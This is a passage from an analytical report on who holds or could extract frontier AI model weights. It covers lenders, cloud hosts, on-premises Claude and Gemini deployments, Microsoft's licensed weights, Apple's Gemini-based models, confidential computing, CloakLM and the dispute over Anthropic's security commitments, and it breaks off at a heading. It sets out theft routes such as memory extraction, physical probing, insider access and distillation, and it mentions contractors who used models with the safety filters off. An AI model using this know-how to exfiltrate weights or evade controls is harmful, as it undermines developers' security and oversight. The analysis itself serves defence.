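| Anthropic: SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX | Almost certainly at Colossus 1; not known at Colossus 2 |
| Anthropic: leased TPUs in dedicated sites | Broadcom or a financing company | Fluidstack at some sites | Not known; most of the chips arrive from 2027 |
| Anthropic: Lambda, Nscale and Akamai | Probably the supplier | Probably the supplier | Not known; some of the capacity is conditional |
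| OpenAI: Oracle | Oracle | Oracle, in leased buildings | Known at Abilene; not established for the later Stargate sites |
| OpenAI: CoreWeave | CoreWeave | CoreWeave | Likely |
| OpenAI: Google Cloud | Google | Google | Known, for ChatGPT and the API |
| OpenAI: Cerebras | Cerebras | Cerebras | Known for one small coding model |

### Whether a lender could end up with a copy

Many of these companies borrow to buy chips and offer the chips as collateral, which the lender can take if the borrower stops paying. CoreWeave, for example, closed a $2.6 billion loan in July 2025 to buy equipment for its OpenAI contract. A lender that repossesses the hardware gets no right to use a model stored on it, but could still end up with the files.

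A lender that took only the accelerators would not get the weights, because accelerator memory loses its contents soon after the power is cut. It would also need the drives, which would be useless if the developer had encrypted them and kept the keys. A lender would normally try to keep the tenant and collect the payments anyway, because a rack of chips is worth more earning rent than sitting in a warehouse.

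The effect of a default depends on which company the lender takes over. If the financing company in the Apollo and Blackstone plan failed, the lenders would gain control of a business that owns TPUs and collects rent. Anthropic would have a new lessor, but the accounts, keys and site staff could stay the same. If an operator such as CoreWeave failed, its lenders or a buyer might take over the technicians, the network and the management controllers as well. The new owner would have as much access to the weights as the old one did, and the developer might have had no say in choosing it.

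A badly run bankruptcy seems more dangerous than a lender who wants the model. An operator that runs out of money may lay off its guards and technicians, and contractors may strip racks for sale before anyone checks the drives. The developer could erase its files remotely, but only while someone is still paying for the power and the network.

Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that some of its providers depend on outside financing and might deliver late or not at all without it. A week earlier, Musk had written that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers. He predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 small cloud companies. Musk competes with those companies for tenants, so his forecast is hardly neutral. Consolidation would change who has custody of the weights even if the hardware stayed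 in place, because the buyer of a failed operator would take over machines already running a developer's models.

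## Copies placed with customers and device makers

On December 2, 2026, Amazon and Anthropic announced that AWS would run Claude in customers' data centers. AWS installs and operates its own machines in a bank's or government's building, whereas in the rentals described above, the developer's weights go into a landlord's building. Google has sold Gemini on similar terms since 2025. Two other arrangements also give a company rights over weights. Microsoft lets customers license and adapt its MAI models, and Apple builds models for its devices from Gemini.

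### Claude inside a customer's data center

AWS launched AWS AI Factories in December 2025. Amazon said at the time that the service puts dedicated AWS equipment in a customer's facility and operates it like a private AWS Region. Each site serves one customer or a group the customer chooses, such as the agencies of one government. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), these sites now offer Claude through Bedrock, and all the model's computation takes place in the customer's building.

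Customers can choose from the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. Fable is available in only some regions, according to Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026). OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) and Boero's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026).

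A site can use Amazon's Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips, several types of Nvidia GPU, or a mixture. According to Amazon, customers provide space and power, while AWS deploys and manages the equipment. Wheatley writes that customers provide the data center hardware, but Amazon is the better source on its own product. AWS is therefore much like a tenant that brings its servers into a leased building where someone else controls physical access. The customer may not control that access either, because AWS also accepts sites that the customer leases from a co-location company, which rents data center space to many businesses.

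No customer is confirmed to have Claude running on its premises yet. Wheatley describes the Turkish bank Akbank as already using it, but Amazon lists Akbank, the Brazilian legal technology company Forlex and the energy company Petrobras only as "looking to" adopt it. AWS needs three to six months to set up a site once the data center is ready, so a customer starting from scratch in December would wait until at least March 2027. A customer with an existing AI Factory might get Claude much sooner. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* (2026) notes that Amazon gave no price or list of countries and did not say whether the offer was generally available or still in preview.

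### Who runs the machines and holds the keys

Only AWS personnel may operate the equipment. The customer's administrator decides which AWS accounts can use the site, and people with those accounts send prompts to Claude through the usual Bedrock API. They have no more access to the weights than any other Bedrock customer, even if the servers are in their own building.

The site also stays connected to a "parent" AWS Region. Customers manage their use of the site through that Region's website and API, but prompts and answers stay in the building unless the customer links its work to outside services. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, found that neither AWS nor Anthropic describes running Claude there without an outside connection. The permanent link lets AWS deliver new models and supervise its machines, but someone could also use it to take the weights out. AWS advertises high-bandwidth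 connections to the Region and to the customer's own network. To cap outgoing traffic, a developer would need AWS to apply the cap to the machines that hold the weights.

AWS offers customers encryption keys for their own data, including keys they can store outside AWS. AWS and Anthropic have not disclosed who controls the keys to Claude's weights. On Bedrock in AWS's own Regions, AWS keeps the weights in accounts that Anthropic can't enter, so AWS probably controls the keys on customers' sites too. Giving them to the customer would make little sense, because anyone with both the keys and the drives could copy the model.

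AWS will also agree to use local staff of a particular nationality or with a particular security clearance. A government would want this to protect its own secrets, but the restriction could make the weights less safe. AWS would have fewer people to choose from, and the technicians servicing the machines might be citizens of the country whose government controls the building. That government could pressure them far more easily than an engineer in the United States.

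### Whether the customer could extract the weights

The contract presumably forbids extracting the model weights, and a customer with no login can't simply copy the files. Stealing the drives would not help without the encryption keys, so the customer would have to attack the machines while they are running.

Amazon says Nitro v7 is one reason Anthropic allowed Claude onto customers' premises (Сизов, 2026, *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*). Nitro v7 is the latest version of the hardware that separates the work on an AWS server from the server's operators. Amazon also says that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements, but neither company has published those requirements.

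AWS says its staff have no way to log in to Nitro machines or read their memory, but Cornelißen found no independent audit of this promise. AWS makes it to reassure customers who worry that AWS will read their prompts. Weights placed with a customer need protection from that customer, whose guards, electricians and contractors can get near the servers at any hour. Blocking remote logins does little against someone who opens a server and attaches probes to its circuit board. Sealed hardware makes such attacks harder and more expensive, but researchers with physical access have defeated several designs.

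Akbank would have little reason to try this, since it would need specialists and would risk destroying its relationship with AWS to get a model it could already use legally. An intelligence agency would have more to gain, and some AI Factories are for governments or companies close to them. Amazon (2025) named HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company, as an early customer, with an "AI Zone" of up to 150,000 chips, about two-thirds as many as Anthropic first rented at Colossus 1. Amazon did not name HUMAIN among the organizations interested in Claude, but the AI Zone shows how large these sites can be and who might control the buildings.

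A customer could also copy some of Claude's abilities without access to the weights by training another model on a large number of Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. As elsewhere on Bedrock, Anthropic could not watch for this and would have to rely on AWS to spot suspicious patterns. However, KBY Technologies says customers still need to ask AWS which logs and usage data leave the site. A customer with dedicated accelerators can also run them day and night without competing for capacity.

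### How AWS and Anthropic could withdraw Claude

AWS could make the site reject requests, delete the decryption keys or stop supplying new versions. Anthropic could ask AWS to do these things but probably couldn't do them itself. To remove the copy and confirm that it was gone, AWS would need either a working connection to the site or access to the building.

A government that hosted an AI Factory might fall out with Washington, cut the connection and bar AWS's technicians. The weights would then remain in memory until the power went off, unless AWS had set the machines to erase their keys when they lost contact. The government might be able to keep using Claude for a while, but it would get no updates or repairs, and to copy the model it would have to get past the hardware protections.

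The risk for a customer that obeys the contract is that AWS or Anthropic will stop the service. Cornelißen points out that the two companies decide which models run and that neither gives the customer a right to take the weights away. He thinks a customer would need an open-weight model to be sure it could continue if its suppliers refused or were forbidden to help.

### Microsoft's MAI Licensed Weights

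Microsoft announced MAI Licensed Weights in November 2026. Companies receive a license to the weights of Microsoft's own MAI models but may run them only in Azure, according to *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen* (Dobler, 2026). *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure* (Maldonado, 2026) describes a customized model that runs in the customer's part of Azure and whose weights Microsoft does not publish.

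The models are good enough to be worth protecting. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that MAI Code 2 achieved 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price. Customers adapt MAI models by training them on examples of their own work. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Frontier Tuning* reports that a version for the telephone company AT&T analyzed 5G networks better than GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fiftieth of the cost. At Woven by Toyota, which writes software for cars, a tuned model got 44% of a set of code corrections right the first time, whereas people had needed to rework frontier models' attempts. Microsoft will at first offer the licensed weights only through "Frontier Company" engagements, arranged with its sales staff.

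The license gives the customer a legal right to the weights but not free possession of them. The customer may adapt the model beyond the tuning that an ordinary managed service offers, but can't move the result to another cloud or to its own hardware. Microsoft still has the machines and can presumably close the account if the customer stops paying or breaks the terms.

The restriction has a technical reason as well as a commercial one. A tuned model's weights are Microsoft's original weights plus the changes made by the customer's training, and the customer can't run those changes alone. A customer that could take away the tuned weights would have a complete model, usually close to the original in ability, and would not need to recover the original weights. Microsoft therefore can't let customers remove their tuned models without also giving away most of what its own training produced.

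This limits how far customers own the models they build. When Microsoft introduced its tuning service, Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* told customers that they would be building their "own model" and that their institutional knowledge would stay theirs. Customers who left Azure could keep the documents and examples they used for training, but would have to repeat the training on another model.

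The security of the license also depends on whether customers can open the weight files. If they can, only their promise keeps the weights in Azure, and a careless administrator at any licensee could leak the model. If the files stay in storage that only Microsoft's software can read, the license adds little risk. Microsoft keeps MAI's weights in Azure by choice, since it already offers software that lets customers run large AI models on their own hardware with no connection to its cloud.

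### Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud

Google went further than AWS by offering Gemini at sites with no connection to Google. In April 2025, it announced that it would bring Gemini to Google Distributed Cloud, the hardware and software that run Google's cloud services in a customer's building. It made Gemini generally available for disconnected sites that August. Two Singapore government technology agencies were among the first customers.

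The cloud company partly manages a connected site, such as an AI Factory. A disconnected or "air-gapped" site never needs to connect to Google or the public internet, and staff bring in software updates through a controlled transfer. Such sites suit military and intelligence agencies, which can't connect their most secret networks to a commercial cloud. Either Google or an approved contractor can operate them.

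Google develops Gemini and supplies the system it runs on, so no other cloud company has to receive the weights first. The system uses Nvidia GPUs with confidential computing, which is meant to protect the customer's data from the operator and Gemini from the customer. At a site with no connection, this protection has to work without outside supervision, because Google would not receive an alarm.

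The air gap makes theft over the internet much harder. An attacker would need an insider, a compromised update or physical access to the machines. But the air gap also prevents Google from switching off the model remotely. Google could make the software stop unless it received a new license file every few months, which would keep the site dependent on Google. Without such a limit, the operator could keep running the installed version for as long as the hardware lasted. The customer would then have a usable copy for practical purposes, even if it could never read the weight files. Anthropic was in a similar position with Claude on the Pentagon's systems.

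### Apple's Gemini-based models

Apple appears to have more freedom with another company's weights than any customer of the services above. On January 12, 2026, Apple and Google jointly announced a multi-year deal to base the next generation of Apple's foundation models, which power features such as the Siri assistant, on Gemini models and Google's cloud technology. They said Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI features, would "continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute".

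Private Cloud Compute is Apple's system for requests too demanding for a phone. Apple introduced it in 2024 on servers with chips of its own design, and built it so that even Apple's staff could not log in to read users' requests. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year for a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters and would run it on these servers. At one byte per parameter, each copy would take up 1.2 TB. Under the arrangement Bloomberg described, Apple would control the servers holding at least some Gemini-based weights.

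Bloomberg reported later in January that Apple and Google were discussing whether Google would host a more capable version of Siri on its own TPUs. The joint statement's mention of Google's cloud technology could refer to such hosting or to the machines Apple uses for training. If Google ran the larger model, Apple would hold only the weights of the smaller ones.

The Information reported in March 2026 that Apple had complete access to Gemini in its own data centers and could distill it into smaller models. This is the strongest evidence about Apple's rights, but it is weaker than the evidence for Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology because Apple and Google have not published their contract. The report fits the companies' announcement, because Apple would need some way to turn a model of Gemini's size into one that runs on a phone. The on-device model Apple described in 2025 had about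 3 billion parameters, 1/400 of the number reported for Gemini.

Having a model's weights makes it easier to distill the model effectively into a smaller one. A model produces text by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and then choosing one. An outside customer usually sees only the chosen token. A company that runs the model itself can record all the probabilities and train the smaller model to match them. If Gemini gives "Paris" a probability of 90% and "Lyon" 6%, the smaller model learns from both numbers, so it learns more from each example than it would from the word "Paris" alone.

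Even with permission to distill Gemini, Apple may be barred from selling the original model, passing it to another company or using it to build a competitor to Google's cloud business. Google could stop delivering new versions and require Apple to delete the large model when the deal expires. The distilled models would be much harder to withdraw, since they contain none of Gemini's original weights and may already be on hundreds of millions of devices. Phone owners physically hold those copies, and a skilled owner may be able to extract the weights. The loss to Google would be modest, because a model that fits on a phone has only a small part of Gemini's ability.

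### The four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Legal right | Physical custody | Operational access | Means of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in AWS AI Factories | AWS may serve the model; the customer may only use the service | AWS's machines in the customer's building | AWS | AWS can stop the service or delete keys while it has a connection or staff on site |
| MAI Licensed Weights | The customer may adapt the model and run it in Azure | Microsoft | The customer can tune and run the model; its access to the files is unclear | Microsoft can close the account or end the license |
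| Gemini on disconnected Google Distributed Cloud sites | The customer may use the model on its site | Customer's building | Google or an approved contractor | No remote shutdown; Google can withhold updates, and perhaps license renewals |
| Gemini-based models at Apple | Apple may reportedly distill Gemini as well as use it | Apple for at least some models; phone owners for the small ones | Apple, and possibly Google for the largest model | Google can end the license but can't easily recall distilled models |

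In the first two rows, a bank with an AI Factory has Claude on its premises but no right to the weights, while an MAI licensee has a right to the weights but no copy on site. Apple is the only one of these customers that appears to have all three of a license, physical custody and operational access.

### Whether more sites make the weights less safe

The vendors argue that some customers have no acceptable alternative. Laws or regulators may require a bank's records to stay in the country, and a hospital or ministry may refuse to let its data leave its own buildings. AWS says such customers want control over where their data is and who can access it, as well as operational independence, which includes being able to keep working through a disruption. An AI Factory helps much more with control over data than with independence, because AWS still runs it.

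The developers could also lose business to open-weight models, which companies can already run on their own hardware. Сизов gives this risk as a likely commercial reason for Anthropic to allow Claude on customers' sites. If the hardware protections work, Anthropic can win these customers without giving them the weights.

The objection is that every site is another place from which someone might steal the model. If 20 sites each had an independent 1% chance of a successful theft in a year, the probability of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A single theft would be enough to expose the model, because every site that offers it holds the same weights.

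The 1% is only an illustration, and the chances would not be independent. AWS uses the same Nitro hardware everywhere, so an attacker who found a flaw in it could exploit it at whichever site had the weakest guards. Good hardware would reduce the risk at every site, but a customer that is itself the attacker has more time and privacy than a burglar to look for flaws.

The objection is therefore much stronger for a site controlled by a foreign government than for one at a commercial bank. It is also weaker for MAI Licensed Weights, which adds no buildings. A developer can also limit the damage by choosing which models leave the cloud companies' own data centers. Anthropic and AWS already restrict Fable to certain regions, but they have not said whether the reason is theft prevention, export rules or a shortage of suitable machines.

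## What a host can do with the weights on its machines

A contract sets out what a host may do with a developer's model weights, but what it can do depends on encryption, hardware and who controls the software. Encryption protects the weights well while they are stored on a drive or sent over a network, but not while the model is running.

### From the drive to the accelerator

Hosts normally encrypt weights in storage. The key is usually kept in a key management service, a hardened system that decrypts data only for accounts on an approved list. Only people who can use the key or change the list could therefore misuse the stored weights, and they are a much smaller group than those with physical access to the drives. A developer that rents servers can run its own key service, although many customers use the host's because it is easier.

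Network encryption protects the weights between two machines, but each machine can read what it sends or receives. A developer can also encrypt the files before sending them and send the key separately, which keeps out the staff who run the network. In a managed model service, though, the host eventually has to get the key to run the model.

To load a model, a server obtains the key, decrypts the files in its main memory and copies the weights to its accelerators. Someone with enough control over the server could then read them. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes the risk that administrators with the highest privileges could inspect a machine's memory and extract the weights. Jain and colleagues write that the link between the processor and the accelerators is also unencrypted on ordinary servers.

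The weights then stay in the accelerators' memory for as long as the service runs, which may be weeks. They have to be readable there because running a model consists mostly of multiplying weights by other numbers. If a weight of 0.5 were encrypted, it would look like a random number, and multiplying it by an input of 2 would not give 1. There are ways to compute directly on encrypted numbers, but they are far too slow for a large model.

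The table shows who at the host could get readable weights at each stage if the host uses no special hardware protection.

| Stage | State of the weights | Managed model service | Servers the developer rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted | Anyone who can use the host's keys | Nobody, if the developer keeps the keys |
| Transfer | Encrypted | Anyone who controls the receiving system | Nobody, if the developer controls both ends |
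| Loading | Readable in main memory and on the link to the accelerators | Administrators of the servers and people who can change their software | Hypervisor administrators on virtual machines; on bare metal, people with control of the firmware or physical access |
| Inference | Readable in accelerator memory | The same people, for as long as the model runs | The same people, for as long as the model runs |

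AWS has removed human logins from Bedrock's inference machines, so the people who could still access the weights are mainly those who write and approve the software.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights after they are loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how it works on a server with Intel processors and Nvidia B200 accelerators. The server starts an isolated virtual machine, and the processor encrypts that machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never have. The accelerators start in a matching mode and encrypt the data they exchange with the processor and each other. The host's administrators can still switch off the virtual machine, but if they try to read its memory they get scrambled data. The hardware also detects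 attempts to alter the memory, which makes it harder for a host to tamper with a model secretly.

Before sending the weights, the developer also uses remote attestation to check that the isolated environment is running the right software. This works like the fingerprint check inside Bedrock. The processor and accelerators sign their reports with keys that trace back to the chips' manufacturers, so the host can't forge them. If the software is on the approved list, a key server sends the decryption key in a form that only the isolated environment can open, and the weights are decrypted inside it.

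Whether this protects a developer from its host depends on who runs the key server. On Bedrock, AWS approves the software itself, so the check doesn't protect Anthropic from AWS. If Anthropic ran the key server, AWS would need its approval to change the software that handles Claude. This would slow urgent repairs, but Anthropic would gain a new way to withdraw its model. If Anthropic used it, machines already running Claude would continue to run it but could not reload it after a restart.

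Speed used to be a serious objection to confidential computing. Jain and colleagues cite earlier measurements of a 10% to 20% delay. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential computing company, found that a well-configured server lost only 1% to 3% of its output, while one running unadapted standard software lost 30% to 40%. The loss was 10% to 13% during training, when the accelerators exchange much more data with each other.

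The large slowdowns came mostly from the processor sending each calculation to the accelerators as a separate job, because encryption adds at least 12 microseconds to each job. In a simulated model that needed 181 jobs per step, confidential mode made a step take 2.4 times as long. When the software bundled all the jobs into one, the step took only 4% longer. These results are for a single server with eight accelerators. A frontier model may need several servers, so the slowdown for a company such as OpenAI could be larger.

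### What hyperscalers offer and developers use

All three hyperscalers sell some form of confidential computing. Amazon has Nitro Enclaves, and Microsoft and Google rent out confidential virtual machines. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes another Microsoft product, Azure Confidential AI Inferencing, which runs a language model in an isolated environment and publishes a list of the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. Customers buy these products mainly to keep their data from the cloud company, but a developer could use the same hardware to protect its weights.

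Developers have so far said more about wanting the technology than about using it. Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI has called for trusted computing on accelerators, that Anthropic co-published a paper on confidential inference, and that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models. In July 2026 they described two joint projects as underway, one between Microsoft and OpenAI and the other between Amazon and Anthropic. They also called the gap between demonstrations and production systems "substantial", and listed key management, monitoring and incident investigation among the unsolved problems. Crashes, for example, are harder to diagnose when engineers can't look inside the isolated environment.

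Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced that its frontier models run under confidential computing on another company's cloud. The clearest case of a frontier model running this way is Gemini at customers' disconnected sites, where Google developed the model and also supplies the system.

### The limits against someone with physical access

Confidential computing protects weights much better from a host's software engineers than from people who can open its servers. Chipmakers accepted this limitation when they designed the technology for the cloud. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend toward isolated environments that barely slow computation, even if they no longer resist physical attack.

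Under this design, the developer must therefore trust the host in one role but not in another. *C8s* (2026), a plan for running confidential workloads across many machines, treats the operator of the hypervisor as a possible attacker but assumes that the owner of the hardware is honest. The paper acknowledges that these are usually the same company in a public cloud. A developer that relied on such a system at Amazon would be well protected against Amazon's administrators but would depend on Amazon not to tamper with its own servers.

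Sources disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in the accelerator's memory, where they spend most of their time. Asad and Grunseid say they are. According to Jain and colleagues, the hardware only controls who may read that memory and leaves the weights unencrypted, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. Jain and colleagues are probably right, since Asad and Grunseid did not test any security property, and their list of what the hardware encrypts includes the links and the command channel but not the memory. Tapping the memory would take expensive equipment and skill because it usually sits in the same package as the processor, but a host has all the time it needs with its own machines.

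The protected area is also limited in size. The largest one that Jain and colleagues describe is a single Nvidia rack with 72 accelerators, and the hardware doesn't encrypt traffic between racks. If a model runs across several machines, one machine without the feature is enough to break the protection. The 32-accelerator layout for Kimi K3 would fit inside such a rack, but a much larger model might not.

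On an Azure server, Intel and Nvidia vouch for the hardware, so Microsoft could not fake an attestation report without their keys. But many copies of Claude run on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. If Amazon makes the chip, runs the server and signs the report, Anthropic has to trust Amazon about what the server is running. An independent auditor could reduce this problem by inspecting the chip's design and how Amazon handles the signing keys.

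### CloakLM

Jain and colleagues built CloakLM to make readable weights harder to use if someone extracts them from an accelerator's memory. It is ordinary software, so it works on machines without confidential computing. They assume that the developer controls everything on its own server, including the operating system and the hypervisor, and that the attacker is elsewhere in the data center, such as a technician with access to the server's connections or another customer on the same network. They therefore distrust the infrastructure's owner only with regard to the hardware. That fits a developer renting whole servers, as Anthropic may be doing at Colossus 1, but not Bedrock, where AWS runs the software that CloakLM would have to rely on.

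Programs that serve models usually store the weights in long, unbroken stretches of memory, in the order the model uses them. A thief with a raw copy of the memory can use that order to rebuild the model. To make this harder, CloakLM loads the layers in a random order and scatters the small blocks of memory that each one occupies, while the server keeps a private map so that the model still runs normally. The weights remain readable, but a thief has to work out their order. CloakLM also fills the link between the processor and the accelerators with dummy traffic, which slows down anyone using the link to copy the weights.

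In one test, Jain and colleagues copied an accelerator's memory and tried to rebuild the model from it. Without CloakLM, they recovered up to 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they could not recover even 64 MB in that time. CloakLM's dummy traffic increased the time to copy out 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. They also simulated a tap on the link, using a small image-recognition model. The rebuilt model was right about 90% of the time without CloakLM and about 50% with it, no better than guessing between its two possible answers.

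CloakLM caused no measurable delay once a model was running. Loading took 9 seconds longer for a model with 8 billion parameters and about 36 seconds longer for one with 30 billion. The server can reshuffle the memory during operation to hinder a thief who watches for a long time, but doing so more than about once every thousand steps slows the model's answers.

These results are encouraging for such a lightweight defense, but they don't show that CloakLM would stop a determined host. Jain and colleagues want to make rebuilding a stolen model as expensive as training a new one. Their test shows only that one method of rebuilding it didn't succeed within eight hours. The stolen copy still contains all the numbers, and a thief could spend months looking for a better way to sort them. The largest model they used was about a hundredth the size of Kimi K3. A bigger model has more pieces to sort,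 which should help the defender, but nobody has tested CloakLM at that scale.

### The SL5 Standard and a developer that uses several clouds

Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for SL5, RAND's highest security level, instead aims for protections that would still work if an intruder had already taken over the software. It confines each weight enclave to one building and forbids direct network links between enclaves. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and anything too large for that limit must travel on encrypted drives. Machines inside run only code that the developer has tested and signed, and at least two people with the highest clearance must be present in the secure rooms.

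If a developer such as Anthropic, whose models run in the data centers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, tried to follow these rules at every site, neither the one-facility rule nor the encrypted drives would be much of an obstacle. The developer could set up a separate enclave in each building. Because the weights of a finished model don't change, a courier could carry a terabyte to each site on one drive for every release, which would delay launches by a few days. Training across several sites would be much harder because the sites have to exchange updates constantly, and Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open problem.

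The cap on outgoing data would be far more limiting. To make stealing a one-terabyte model take at least a year, the developer would have to limit the enclave's output to about 32 kilobytes a second. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 8,000 tokens a second, enough for 160 people at 50 tokens a second each. Compressing the text would help a little, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's private reasoning before sending out its answers. But a commercial site serves many thousands of people at once. Thiergart and colleagues recognize that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and that a developer would otherwise need another defense.

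Two other rules would end the attempt. The standard bans all connections to outside networks, so customers could not reach the model. It also requires tamper protection for accelerators wherever the weights are unencrypted, and Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attacks. A chipmaker would need years to design this protection, even if it agreed to add it.

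A developer therefore can't meet the draft standard for a model that it serves to the public from several clouds. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a company to get more value from using its best model internally than from selling it. If it were willing to hold that model back, it could keep it in enclaves and sell less capable models through the clouds.

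### The dispute over Anthropic's security commitments

Anthropic had promised to protect its weights against certain attackers, and in late 2025 it got into a public argument over whether those attackers included its own hosts. The promise was part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards that Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) then in force, ASL-3 had to protect against most attempts at theft by several groups, including criminal hackers and "corporate espionage teams". It did not have to stop attacks by states that specifically targeted Anthropic, or by about ten other organizations with similar resources. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic had also excluded "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined as insiders who have access to systems that process the weights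 or can request temporary access to them.

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the internet forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them. Amazon and Google had copies of Claude in ordinary data centers. If a senior executive at either company ordered the weights stolen, the company's espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could alter the access logs. Habryka thought a competent team would succeed without much difficulty, so Anthropic was probably breaking the security commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy. He objected to that breach, though he did not think using these hosts was especially reckless.

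Habryka added that Anthropic's new deal with Microsoft made the problem worse, because he thought Microsoft's data centers were less secure and assumed that Claude's weights were now in them. That assumption was largely mistaken, because Anthropic was still running Claude for Microsoft's customers on its own infrastructure.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, with no exceptions for clouds. According to Habryka, Clinton then wrote that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was outside the policy's scope. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft at the current level of AI.

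The argument then shifted to who counts as an insider. Habryka said that everyone he had asked took the word to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that if it included everyone at the hosts with access to the relevant machines, the exclusion would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of the 50 to 100 that readers expected. Karnofsky pointed to the broader definition used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. But he meant people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and he didn't believe that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had such access.

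Karnofsky's definition created a new difficulty for Anthropic, because a cloud executive without authorized access to the weights would not count as a sophisticated insider. Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage would therefore still cover attempts by that executive's team to take the weights. Karnofsky thought such people would find this quite difficult, though he wasn't confident. He also said he was unsure why Anthropic had defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems rather than to weights, and that he would push for clearer wording.

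Habryka read the policy's text more accurately. Anthropic's changelog entry for the May 2025 change referred to the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft", which sounds like its own staff. Anthropic has the stronger case that such a theft is unlikely. Habryka himself estimated only about a 6% chance that Microsoft, Google or Amazon would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Neither he nor Anthropic published evidence about the hosts' actual defenses, so it is still unknown whether Anthropic was breaking its promise.

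Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, including "a number of noteworthy security controls". It no longer lists the attackers that those controls must stop, and it doesn't mention cloud hosts or corporate espionage.

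The current policy also includes recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. For AI that could automate research, the policy recommends security at roughly RAND's SL4, strong enough to prevent theft by leading states. But companies under a credible safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". If Google and Anthropic were both under such a regime, Anthropic could meet the recommendation without protecting Claude's weights from Google.

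Anthropic no longer makes a specific, testable promise about hosts. It does publish a risk report every three to six months describing its safeguards, with sensitive parts removed, and the executive responsible for its policy must check major deployment contracts against that policy. Habryka did not regret the loss of the old promises. "The old RSP was obviously unworkable," he wrote in a comment quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and he thought Anthropic should never have published it.

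### The case that hyperscalers are safer

Amazon, Google or Microsoft might protect a young developer's weights better than the developer would by itself. All three have guarded other companies' secrets for many years, and they design much of their own hardware and firmware. A developer that built its own data centers would need to hire and train guards, firmware engineers and investigators while its staff and computing capacity were growing several times over.

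Hyperscalers also have a lot to lose. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), which proposes a way to keep customers' prompts private, assumes that cloud companies will follow the agreed procedures because cheating would damage their revenue and reputation. As with SpaceX, this risk makes management unlikely to order a theft but does less to deter a single dishonest employee.

Anthropic's record gives the case some support. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in 2026 and used its models for unauthorized work. For about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and closed the gap the same day.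 Nobody took any weights, and a service for contractors is easier to break into than a weight store, so the incident is only modest evidence about how well Anthropic protects its weights. But it suggests that a fast-growing company can lose track of who is using its best models.

Even if hyperscalers have better security, a developer benefits only if their sites replace weaker ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that thieves have a 5% chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer's own site and a 1% chance at a hyperscaler's. Moving all the weights to the hyperscaler would reduce the risk to 1%, but keeping them at both sites would increase it to about 6%. Developers usually do keep copies for their own research when they deliver a model to a cloud company.

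Anthropic already trains and serves Claude largely on hyperscalers' machines, so its practical choice is who operates the model there. The Claude Platform on AWS gives it Amazon's buildings, guards and hardware without handing the model to AWS's engineers, whereas Bedrock does hand it to them. The hyperscalers' strengths are therefore a better reason to rent their machines than to let them run the model, unless their engineers would also operate it more carefully than the developer's own. Few of the smaller hosts from which OpenAI and Anthropic now rent have comparable security teams, so the hyperscalers' strengths are no reason to trust those hosts.

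## How many organizations hold a usable copy

In early December 2026, between two and five outside organizations could run OpenAI's leading released models without its help. The range was the same for Anthropic's models. It is wide because several companies have the weights on their machines but may not be able to use them.

### Rules for counting

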